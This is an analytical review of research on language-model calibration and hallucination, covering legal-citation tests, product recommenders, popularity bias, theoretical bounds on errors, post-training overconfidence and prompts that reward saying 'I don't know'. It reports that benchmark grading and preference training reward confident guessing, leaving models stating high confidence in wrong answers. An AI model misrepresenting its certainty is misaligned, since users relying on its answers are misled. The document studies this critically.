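Dahl and colleagues write that calibration was poorer on questions about lower courts. Their table supports this for the question of which court decided the case, where the ECE was close to zero for the Supreme Court and much higher for the other two levels. But the reporter citation identifies the Supreme Court, so the low ECE there is weak evidence of how well the models had learned those cases.

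The other three questions with an ECE at every court level ask whether a case exists, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. With examples in the prompt, the ECE was lower for the district courts than for the Supreme Court in ten of twelve comparisons (four models on three questions). The exceptions were GPT-3.5 on whether a case exists and Llama 2 on who wrote the opinion. Without examples, the ECE was also lower for the district courts in most comparisons.

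With the question about the court included, the average ECE over the four questions was highest for the appeals courts in all four models and lowest for the district courts in every model except Llama 2. The table therefore doesn't show a steady decline in calibration from the top of the court system to the bottom.

PaLM 2's citations show that ECE can shrink simply because a model has almost no right answers and its wrong ones don't agree. On the existence question, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.149 for the Supreme Court to 0.024 for the district courts, mainly because it said "yes" more often and every case was real. Neither improvement came from knowing more about obscure cases, so the lower ECEs don't show that the models were better at detecting their own limits on district court cases.

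### Confidence and PageRank

Court level is a crude measure of prominence, since the Supreme Court has decided many forgotten cases and some district court rulings are famous. It would be better to compare Supreme Court cases with different PageRank scores. Cases from the same year would have the same few possible authors, so the number of possible answers couldn't explain a fall in confidence.

Dahl and colleagues compared accuracy with a case's citation prominence, but did not do the same for confidence. They plotted hallucination rates against PageRank percentile and reported calibration results separately by question, court level and model. The instructions for their published code explain how to redraw the paper's figures and don't mention a plot of confidence against PageRank.

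Such a plot might need no new queries. Dahl and colleagues released the models' responses, and if these include the ten samples per question, anyone could group the Supreme Court cases by PageRank and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. It would be best to plot each type of question separately, because in a pooled chart, consistent "yes" answers about whether a case exists could hide uncertainty about who wrote its opinion.

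Accuracy improves steeply past about the 90th percentile. If confidence rose just as steeply there, the models would have some signal that separated the best-known cases from the rest. If confidence rose gradually across the whole range, overconfidence would probably be greatest just below that point, among cases that are fairly prominent but that the models don't know well.

### Stated confidence about shop products

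The product recommendation test in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* comes closer to this comparison, though it used stated confidence. It gave four models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the 30 most recent items in a user's history and asked for ten recommendations, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if the item wasn't in the catalogue the user's history came from.

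The study measured popularity indirectly. For each user, it held back one item and ranked users by how popular that item was. A user whose held-back item was obscure probably had unusual tastes, so the model had to recommend from a less familiar part of the catalogue. The study didn't rank the recommended titles themselves by popularity, and couldn't have done so for titles the model invented.

On Amazon's toys and games, Mistral's share of real items fell from 52.1% for users with popular hidden items to 28.2% for users with obscure ones, while its ECE rose from 0.342 to 0.588. Adding accuracy to ECE, as with the court cases, gives an average stated confidence of about 0.86 for the first group and 0.87 for the second. Claude's share of real items also fell, and its estimates are 0.74 and 0.75, so neither model was less confident for the group where it was wrong more often.

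The table gives the ECE for all four models on Amazon and on the business listings site Yelp.

| Model | Amazon, popular | Amazon, obscure | Yelp, popular | Yelp, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.588 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.331 | 0.496 | 0.120 | 0.112 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.418 | 0.571 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.185 | 0.193 |

On Amazon, ECE rose substantially for every model. On Yelp, the changes were small, and Llama 3.3's ECE fell slightly. The study also covered the film catalogue MovieLens, but too few users there had obscure hidden items for a comparison.

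Noise in the popularity measure can't easily explain the flat confidence on Amazon, because it would have hidden the fall in accuracy too. Errors in checking items against the catalogue are a more serious concern. Product titles vary so much that different matching methods produced very different hallucination rates. The study used a language model to match titles and compared its matches with 201 human judgments. On Amazon, the model disagreed with the human about 22% of the time, but its errors went in both directions and changed the overall share of real items by only about one percentage point. The study doesn't report whether the errors also cancelled out within each popularity group.

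Confidence barely changed with much larger differences between catalogues in the share of items that were real. Across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, that share ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%, while average stated confidence ranged only from 67 to 86. All four models were underconfident about films, where nearly every title was real, and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points. Each model seemed to have its own usual level of confidence, and whether that was too high or too low depended mainly on the catalogue.

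*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* then tested whether stated confidence could at least help remove invented items. It set confidence cutoffs meant to keep between 80% and 95% of the real items and discarded recommendations below them. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and cutoff, the largest reduction in the hallucination rate was 1.65 points and the median was 0.02. In 18 of them, filtering raised the hallucination rate.

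Confidence may have stayed flat because of how the models interpreted the question. When asked for their confidence in a recommendation, they may have rated how well the item suited the user, not whether the shop stocked it. In that case, the flat confidence wouldn't show that the models can't detect gaps in their knowledge.

The study tested a prompt that referred to the catalogue, using two models and the Yelp data. Llama's average confidence rose from 75.4 to 85.6, while Claude's fell from 67.2 to 53.0. The share of recommended businesses that were real rose for both models, from 87.1% to 98.5% for Llama and to 91.1% for Claude. The prompt also changed which businesses the models recommended, so the test doesn't isolate the wording's effect on confidence. It also doesn't show whether better wording would make confidence fall for obscure toys.

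### Why sampling might detect obscurity when stated numbers don't

Repeated sampling shows how strongly a model favors one answer. If many training passages say that Joseph Story wrote the *Amistad* opinion, a model should give his name a high probability and repeat it in almost every sample. For a forgotten contract dispute, the training text may barely favor one judge over another, so the model spreads its probability over several names and its samples differ. Dahl and colleagues describe this as the theory behind using repeated samples to detect hallucinations, which are more likely when the probability distribution is flat.

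After writing a judge's name, the model makes a separate prediction about which number should follow a request for confidence. It may have learned that "85" is a reasonable reply in many settings, so it can write "85" after any name. The spread of probability over the possible names affects that number only if the model has learned to connect the two. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* suggests that training on human feedback has taught models to keep their stated confidence within a cautious middle range, but it didn't test this explanation.

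The two studies don't show which measure is better, because they also used different models and tasks. Dahl and colleagues asked models from 2023 about court cases and didn't ask for stated confidence. The recommendation study asked newer models to recommend products, running them at temperature 0 without repeated samples. A fair comparison would take both measures from the same model on the same questions, sorted by prominence.

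Sampling can't detect an error that a model keeps repeating, and some models overused certain names. Llama 2 attributed too many Supreme Court opinions to Justice Story, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean. Llama 2 probably overused the names of certain appeals court judges too, since its average confidence in naming these judges was about 0.66 and its accuracy was 0.007.

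## Why do models give confident wrong answers about obscure items?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for confident errors such as the wrong judges Llama 2 repeatedly named. Models may default to famous answers. Some errors may be statistically unavoidable when facts are rare in the training text. Training and grading may reward guessing. A familiar name may also prompt a model to answer even though it never learned the fact. All four could be true at once, but explaining why a model is wrong doesn't necessarily explain why it is confident.

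### Falling back on famous answers

Llama 2 named Joseph Story too often as the author of Supreme Court opinions, and his fame could explain why. PaLM 2's tendency to name John McLean is harder to explain, because he is better known for his dissents, such as the one in *Dred Scott* (1857), than for majority opinions. Perhaps the training text often mentions McLean near the names of cases whose main opinion he didn't write.

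In these errors, the model answers a question about an obscure item with a prominent name. Dahl and colleagues link the high calibration error on questions about authors and courts to this overuse of prominent names. They don't report whether the models were more confident when they named a justice they overuse than when they named someone else.

Ni and colleagues made that kind of comparison outside law, using facts from Wikidata. They asked GPT-3.5 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs, and where 13,309 basketball players were born. Only three of the six models were accurate enough to include in the basketball results. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They also measured the popularity of the item and of the answer, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention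 both.

About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong answer would be more popular. In GPT-3.5's errors about films, the typical wrong director was much less popular than the right one, with pages in 5 Wikipedia language editions against 21. Its errors about basketball players' birthplaces better fit the idea that models guess popular answers. The typical wrong birthplace had pages in 186 editions and the typical right one in 75, and GPT-3.5 gave only about 13 different cities per 100 wrong answers. A big city is a sensible guess because more players come from big cities, but the model should have low confidence in it.

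The next table gives the rank correlation between confidence in wrong answers and each measure of prominence, holding the other two measures constant. Each range covers all the models tested.

| Questions | Articles mentioning item and answer | Answer prominence | Item prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Songs | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
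| Basketball | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same articles as the item. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. The correlation between confidence and shared appearances was no weaker in larger models. For films, it rose slightly across three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.20 to 0.23.

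The pattern disappears in the basketball data. Few articles mention both a player and a city, and the typical wrong answer shared one article with the player, so the number of shared articles varied too little to show a relationship with confidence. The models' average confidence in wrong answers was still 0.74 for basketball, compared with 0.78 for films, so shared mentions can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

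The confidence measure may also exaggerate the effect of fame, because it averages token probabilities, and the rest of a famous name is almost certain once a model has written the first part. Suppose a model gives the first token of a director's name a probability of 0.3. If the name is famous and the next two tokens have a probability of 0.99 each, the average is 0.76. If the name is obscure and they have only 0.6 each, the average is 0.50, even though the choice of director was equally uncertain in both cases. Ni and colleagues, who also use their popularity counts to correct confidence scores, describe the findings as correlations, not proof of a cause.

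### What happens when the wrong options are famous

A multiple-choice test can control which wrong answers are available to the model, which *Popular but Wrong* could not. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* took 12,210 questions from four existing sets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, ranging from famous to obscure. It scored the answers' popularity by Wikipedia page views, then picked three wrong answers at a time to make several versions of each question with the same right answer. All three wrong options are more popular than the right one in the "popular trap" version and less popular in the "reverse" version.

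Across 22 open models, confidence was about the same whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell almost to zero in the most popular group. According to the appendix, this pattern comes from the popular trap, a version of the test in which the most popular option is always wrong. A model that chose at random would also have an accuracy near zero in that group, so the fall doesn't show that the models were drawn to famous options. Because confidence stayed about the same, it gave no warning that these choices were wrong.

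Comparing the versions is a better test. If models are more likely to choose famous options, they should do worse when the wrong options are famous. Averaged over the 22 models and four question sets, accuracy was 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse version, so fame made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. The contrast is also weakened because the reverse version used random wrong options when the researchers couldn't find enough obscure ones.

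Stronger models did show the expected effect on the one question set the researchers gave them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67.3% right in the reverse version and 58.7% in the popular trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.6% and 55.4%.

Another version made "none of the above" the right answer. The open models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. If they had divided their other choices evenly among the three names, each would have received about 30%. The main problem was therefore that the models rarely rejected all three names. Popularity raised the top name's share by only a few percentage points.

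### Errors that follow from rare facts

A model could also make mistakes because its training text leaves out many facts of the kind it has learned to write about. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model that imitates such text well must produce falsehoods. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from patterns in the text.

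Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, and each names the author of one court opinion. The numbers are invented.

| Times each opinion appears | Opinions | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100,000 | 6 million |
| 2 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 2 million |

The Good-Turing estimate, which builds on work by Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next document of this kind will be about an opinion that the training set doesn't contain. It is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of documents, which here is 2 million divided by 10 million, or 20%. If you remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that no other document mentions its opinion. The remaining set is almost the same as the full one, so the chance for the next document should be about the same.

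If a model reproduces the overall pattern of such text, about 20% of its authorship statements should therefore concern opinions that weren't in its training data. The model can't distinguish true statements about these opinions from false ones, so if each opinion has one real author and 99 plausible wrong ones, nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The argument uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. It would still hold if a model memorised all 2 million of them.

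Kalai and colleagues later extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability over the possible facts and training sets,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures miscalibration. With the invented figures and 99 wrong judges per opinion, the error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.04 − δ, or about 0.14 − δ. This bound applies when questions are asked as often as they come up in training. A test that sampled all opinions equally would include more obscure ones, since opinions that appear once make up 65% of those in the table.

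The guarantee disappears when there are few possible answers. For a Supreme Court case with nine possible authors, E is 8, so the second term alone is 0.25, which is more than the 0.20. Authorship of real opinions isn't fully arbitrary either, because the court and the year rule out most judges.

The original theorem needs further assumptions about how unseen facts are distributed. One is that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the error term grows in proportion to the number of training documents, so the theorem guarantees errors only if false statements outnumber true ones by an enormous factor.

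Kalai and Vempala also use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text, whereas the usual definition compares confidence with accuracy. The later theorem needs only a weaker match at a single probability threshold. Neither version implies that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must give confident wrong answers.

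The theory predicts low-confidence errors. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that memorises every fact in its training set and spreads the missing 20% evenly over all the statements it hasn't seen. For an unseen opinion, it would give each of the 100 judges a probability of 1%. It would usually be wrong, but it would rarely give the same answer twice. PaLM 2's invented citations fit this pattern, but Llama 2's repeated judges don't.

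The theory may not explain why models get published cases wrong. Kalai and Vempala argue that references to articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and they suggest limited model capacity as another cause. Published opinions also appear in several databases, though developers may remove the duplicates before training.

### Training and grading that reward guessing

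Developers train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, but it was less so after post-training with reinforcement learning. This suggests that some confident errors start in post-training.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right on each of 400 obscure questions. If it always guesses, it will score about 20 points and give about 380 wrong answers. If it always declines, it will score zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, may give some. They propose stating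 a confidence threshold in each question, with a rule equivalent to the one Terven and colleagues use.

This explains why a model guesses, but not directly why it is confident, since a hesitant guess scores the same as a confident one. Training on such scores could still raise sampling agreement. Suppose a model's training text suggests that one of three judges wrote an opinion, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the model samples names in those proportions, it will be right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), but if it always names the first judge, it will be right 40% of the time. Training for a higher score therefore favours always giving the same name, which produces a sampling agreement of 1.0 even though the answer is wrong 60% of the time.

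*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of post-training by comparing five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061 such answers, 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions.

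Confident right answers also became more common after tuning, so part of the increase in confident wrong answers reflects higher confidence in general. But high confidence also became less reliable. According to the published counts, answers with at least 0.95 confidence were right 96% to 97% of the time in the base models and 74% to 89% in the tuned ones.

The size of the increase is uncertain. One of the paper's tables shows a 35-fold rise for Qwen3-8B, and another shows a tenfold rise. The second table also reports a test of whether the chat format caused the increase, in which three tuned models received the same plain prompts as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase, but their counts suggest otherwise for two of the three models. Removing the chat format eliminated about 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66%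 for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models, so the format was only part of the cause.

Repeated sampling often failed to expose these errors. When sampled ten more times at temperature 0.7, the tuned models repeated 68.4% of their confident errors. A related measure, which groups sampled answers by meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned ones, barely better than chance.

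Huang and colleagues also looked for the true answer in Mistral-7B's token probabilities. When the model was confidently wrong, the true answer's token ranked first only about 4% of the time, in both the base and the tuned version. A low figure is expected, because a model that always writes its top-ranked token will usually be wrong only if the true answer isn't ranked first. The more informative result is that the true answer ranked below 50th in over a third of these errors. In those cases the probabilities showed little sign of the right name, and post-training seems to have made the model more certain of something else.

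The researchers trace this certainty to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the two replies, however wide it already is. To test this explanation, they trained Mistral-7B with and without a limit on the gap. After eight passes through the data, the model made 2,409 confident errors without the limit and 1,559 with it. After one pass, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591. The lack of a limit therefore explains the extra errors from prolonged training much better than the errors already present after one pass.

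None of this shows that benchmark scoring causes confident wrong answers. Preference training could also cause them, because it rewards replies that raters like, and raters may like firm answers for reasons unrelated to leaderboards.

### A familiar name without the fact

In the basketball data, the models' confidence in wrong birthplaces rose slightly with the player's fame, but had little connection with the city's fame or with how often the player and city appeared together. Familiar names may have raised the models' confidence even though the models had not learned where those players were born.

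Studies of models' internal activity support this idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate features, and found some features that were active when a model processed the name of an entity it could recall facts about and others that were active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities, while strengthening those for known names could make it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

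The features that the researchers found using the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have reused an existing representation of familiarity to control refusals. The researchers changed the features and saw the answers change, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between popularity and confidence would be.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the known-entity features respond to his name, but it declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated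 the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

This mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the model's default refusal.

If familiarity causes confident errors, they should be most common for fairly well-known items rather than the most obscure ones. Huang and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with confident errors most frequent for entities that had between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. But that range includes many obscure entities, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models recognised the names.

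Huang and colleagues examined how Mistral-7B's answers formed across its layers. Confident right and wrong answers developed in much the same way, with one answer becoming more likely than the others only in the last 15% of the layers. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found no sign that it encoded a right answer the model didn't give. These results don't rule out a familiarity signal, because the tests looked for the answer and not for recognition of the name. Right and wrong answers also looked similar partly because both groups included only answers that ended with high confidence.

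The evidence for familiarity features is limited in other ways. Ferrando and colleagues studied fairly small models, and Anthropic's researchers found their method's explanations satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies also concern whether a model answers or refuses. Suppressing a refusal doesn't explain why the model gives one wrong name a probability of 0.95 instead of dividing its probability among several.

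Court cases would allow a more direct test, because a case can be familiar without its author being well known. For example, judges cite *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* constantly but usually don't name the justice who wrote the opinion. Researchers could compare such cases with others whose titles appear less often in the training text but whose authors appear equally often. If familiarity with the title makes models overconfident, their wrong answers about who wrote the opinion should have higher confidence for the frequently cited cases.

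## Do models decline to answer more often on obscure items?

A model with unreliable confidence scores could still protect its users by saying "I don't know". The refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that unfamiliar names make this response more likely, so models should decline more often on obscure cases. Dahl and colleagues recorded how often each model declined to answer at each level of court.

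When asked for a case's citation, GPT-4 declined more often if the case was obscure. The table covers prompts that included three worked examples, and its last column excludes the questions GPT-4 declined.

| Court level | Declined | Wrong | Right | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 17.5% | 68.9% | 13.6% | 84% |
| Appeals courts | 52.7% | 46.8% | 0.5% | 99% |
| District courts | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

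Abstentions count as non-hallucinations, so GPT-4's hallucination rate was lowest for the district courts, where it gave almost no correct answers. When it did give a district court citation, the citation was right about one time in 270.

GPT-4 therefore declined more often where it knew less, but not nearly often enough. It answered 27% of the district court questions, even though the scoring rule from Terven and colleagues would have favoured declining all of them, even with a threshold of 1%.

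Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 declined to give a citation less often, at 9.5%, 25.3% and 38.6% for the three levels. GPT-3.5 showed the same trend without examples, at 4.1%, 19.5% and 29.5%, but almost never declined with them. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never declined with either prompt.

The examples also reduced GPT-4's share of correct Supreme Court citations from 28.4% to 13.6% and increased both its refusals and its errors.

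### Refusals depended on the question

GPT-4 almost never declined to say who wrote an opinion. When the prompt included examples, it abstained on 0.3% of Supreme Court cases and 0.1% at each lower court level, even though it nearly always named the wrong judge in the lower courts. If its refusals had depended on how obscure a case was in general, they should have appeared on this task too.

The information in the prompts may explain part of the difference. The authorship question gave the case's name, citation and year. The citation question gave only the name, plus the level of court for lower-court cases, and many American cases share names like *Smith v. United States*. GPT-4 may have declined because it couldn't identify the case from its name, which would happen more often in the lower courts if their case names are less distinctive.

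Requests for a quotation produced the most refusals. Without examples, GPT-4 declined to quote from 69% of Supreme Court opinions and 99.9% of lower-court opinions. Given three examples of successful quotations, it declined for only 15% of Supreme Court cases, 36% of appeals court cases and 26% of district court cases. Nearly all the quotations it then gave were wrong.

Dahl and colleagues included examples in their prompts partly to overcome the reluctance to answer that developers train into commercial models. The results show that a prompt can easily do this without giving the model any more knowledge. They also suggest that some refusals to quote came from a general reluctance to reproduce text, since GPT-4 refused to quote most Supreme Court opinions too.

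### Saying no is different from knowing

A model can also express doubt by denying that a case exists. Dahl and colleagues count this as an answer, not an abstention. The table gives the share of real and invented cases that each model accepted as real when the prompt had no examples.

| Model | Supreme Court: real | Supreme Court: invented | Appeals courts: real | Appeals courts: invented | District courts: real | District courts: invented |
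|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0% | 76% | 3% | 83% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 66% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% |
| PaLM 2 | 95% | 17% | 98% | 67% | 98% | 71% |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 0% | 84% | 0% | 76% | 0% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 rejected nearly all the invented cases, but also 16% to 30% of the real ones. Since both accepted most real cases, they had some way of telling them apart from the invented ones. Dahl and colleagues' conclusion that these two models are simply biased toward denying that any case exists is therefore too strong for this prompt.

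Llama 2 accepted 84% of real appeals court cases but gave the wrong citation for 99.9% of them, so its answers may not have reflected knowledge of the cases. It probably accepted names that looked like typical case names. One of the three worked examples was an invented case, which may explain why Llama 2 rejected every real case when the prompt included the examples.

PaLM 2's results show a clearer effect of prominence. It accepted 17% of the invented Supreme Court cases but about 70% of the invented lower-court ones, even though users would need a warning more for lower-court cases.

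Dahl and colleagues also asked models what a named judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. The older, less knowledgeable GPT-3.5 accepted it for only 34% and 41%. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often because its replies denied that the real case or judge existed. The researchers counted those replies as successes.

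### Newer models asked for legal citations

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 more recent models on questions built from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade. In the main task, a model reads a lawyer's description of a client's problem and must list the authorities the court cited in the original opinion. In a second task, the model is given a few of those citations and must supply the rest. In a third, it must identify a case from its facts, with the names removed.

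The citation tasks use a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list with the share of the list that the model found. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 on the first task and 6.35 on the second.

To measure what models do when they fail, Chen and colleagues define a Misleading Answer Rate:

misleading answer rate = low-scoring replies that name a specific case or citation / all low-scoring replies

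When the models didn't find the right authorities, they nearly always gave other ones instead of declining. Across the three tasks, 20 of the 21 models did this in more than 94% of their low-scoring replies (those with 40 points or fewer). GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate, at 89.24%.

The rate probably overstates how misleading the answers were, because a real and relevant precedent counts as wrong if the original court didn't cite it. Reviewers checked a sample of unmatched citations to separate invented cases from real ones, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each group. The instructions told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant authorities directly, which discourages refusals.

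The differences between models may not reflect caution either. Most replies had a limit of 400 tokens, and a reply cut off before it reached a citation would lower the rate as much as a refusal. The three models with the lowest rates all reason at length before answering, so the limit may have cut off some of their replies.

Chen and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompts for three open models. It began, "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." The table shows how often each model declined on the two citation tasks.

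| Model | Declined, original prompt | Declined, with the instruction | Misleading answer rate, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.2% | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 37.3% | 62.7% |

The instruction reduced fabrication in two of the models but didn't make any model's citations more accurate. At most 0.1% of replies were correct under either prompt. Because almost every reply scored low, the misleading answer rate was 100% minus the percentage of questions the model declined to answer.

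With so few correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the models declined the right questions. A model that refused 37% of the questions at random would have had the same result as Llama. The benchmark doesn't sort its cases by prominence, although the data would allow it. The answer list for one New Jersey question about a car search includes both *Terry v. Ohio*, the famous Supreme Court ruling on stop-and-frisk searches, and a long series of state decisions. Researchers could use such lists to check whether models recall the famous authorities but invent citations in place of the obscure ones.

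### Offering points for "I don't know"

To judge whether a model was right to decline a question, we need to know what it would have answered. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models to give a best guess after every "I don't know". The guess shows whether declining prevented an error or withheld a correct answer.

The I-CALM study used 14,267 questions from PopQA and changed only the prompt. In the first version, the model must state its confidence and is told that it gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 point for a wrong one. The second version adds 0.4 points for saying "I don't know". The third, the full I-CALM prompt, also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

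The next table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 100 questions. The middle two columns, calculated from the published rates, split the declined questions by whether the model's best guess was wrong or right.

| Prompt | Declined | Errors prevented | Correct answers withheld | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers | 15.2 | 13.6 | 1.6 | 48.6% |
| Also 0.4 points for declining | 31.1 | 26.6 | 4.5 | 41.8% |
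| Also five principles | 43.6 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 35.5% |

Even with the full prompt, about four in five refusals prevented an error. But refusals became less selective as they became more common. The reward for declining prevented 13 more errors and withheld 2.9 more correct answers. Adding the principles prevented another 8.4 errors but withheld another 4.1 correct answers. In total, the full prompt withheld 19% of the answers that GPT-5 mini would have got right.

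Zong and colleagues also compared the third of questions whose entities were most popular with the third whose entities were least popular, measuring popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table below gives results for the full prompt. Most of its percentages are calculated from the published ones, and those marked "about" are less exact.

| Model and facts | Wrong if made to answer | Declined | Correct answers withheld | Wrong among answers given | Points earned |
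|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, common | 40% | about 36% | about 18% | about 23% | 2,331 |
| GPT-5 mini, rare | 71% | about 52% | about 22% | 53% | 845 |
| GPT-4o mini, common | 47% | 38% | 19% | 32% | 1,812 |
| GPT-4o mini, rare | 80% | 60% | 15% | 57% | 867 |

Both models declined to answer more often on rare facts. Their refusal rates rose by about 16 and 23 percentage points, less than the rise of about 32 and 33 points in the share of questions they would have got wrong. More than half of the answers they did give about rare facts were wrong.

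Both models declined more often on rare facts, but only GPT-5 mini also withheld a larger share of its correct answers on them than on common facts, and the difference was slight. GPT-4o mini withheld a smaller share, so it was better at separating what it knew from what it didn't on rare facts, even though it knew less about them.

Zong and colleagues split the questions by a popularity field that they describe as page views for the question's target entity, but in PopQA this field describes the answer, not the subject of the question. For example, PopQA includes questions about people's occupations, and "politician" is a popular answer that a model can guess even when it has no information about the person. Splitting the questions by the person's prominence might give a different result.

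### Did the models respond to the points?

Under the announced points, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when p, the chance of being right, is above 0.7. Answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and declining earns 0.4 points.

Under the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's answers were right only 64.5% of the time, so they earned an average of 0.29 points each, less than declining would have earned. The model scored 4,823 points in total, but it would have scored 5,707 by saying "I don't know" to all 14,267 questions.

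On rare facts, both models would have scored higher under the stated rules by never answering. Declining every question in either the common or the rare third would earn about 1,902 points. GPT-5 mini beat that on common facts, with 2,331, but earned less than half of it on rare ones. GPT-4o mini fell just short on common facts and far short on rare ones.

These totals show that the models weren't applying the rule in the prompt. Raising the reward for declining from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the break-even chance from 0.6 to 0.9, so GPT-5 mini should have declined much more often at the higher reward. But its refusal rate with the full prompt was 41% at the lowest reward and 40% at the highest. The totals don't mean that a useful assistant should always decline, since the value of 0.4 was arbitrary.

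More extreme point values gave mixed results. Using a prompt without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which makes answering worthwhile only above a 99.4% chance of being right. The share of wrong answers among those given hardly changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. When they offered 40 points for declining and 1 for a correct answer, GPT-5 mini declined more often, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions, even though declining always scored higher.

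Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, report a similar insensitivity in several frontier models. When they varied the penalty for errors, the models adjusted neither their stated confidence nor their decisions about whether to answer. So mentioning a reward for "I don't know" can make a model more cautious, but a user can't reliably control how cautious it is by changing the size of the reward or penalty.

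### Comparing I-CALM with simpler methods

A simpler method is to tell the model that it may say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. On PopQA, this prompt led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to decline 30% of questions, GPT-5 mini 71%, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 99.8%. GPT-5 mini got only 22% of its remaining answers wrong, but it withheld more than half of its correct answers.

Another method is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer, then discard the answers with the lowest ratings. Zong and colleagues set the cutoff so that each model gave as many answers as it did under I-CALM. To measure how well each method separated errors from correct answers, they subtracted the share of correct answers it withheld from the share of errors it prevented.

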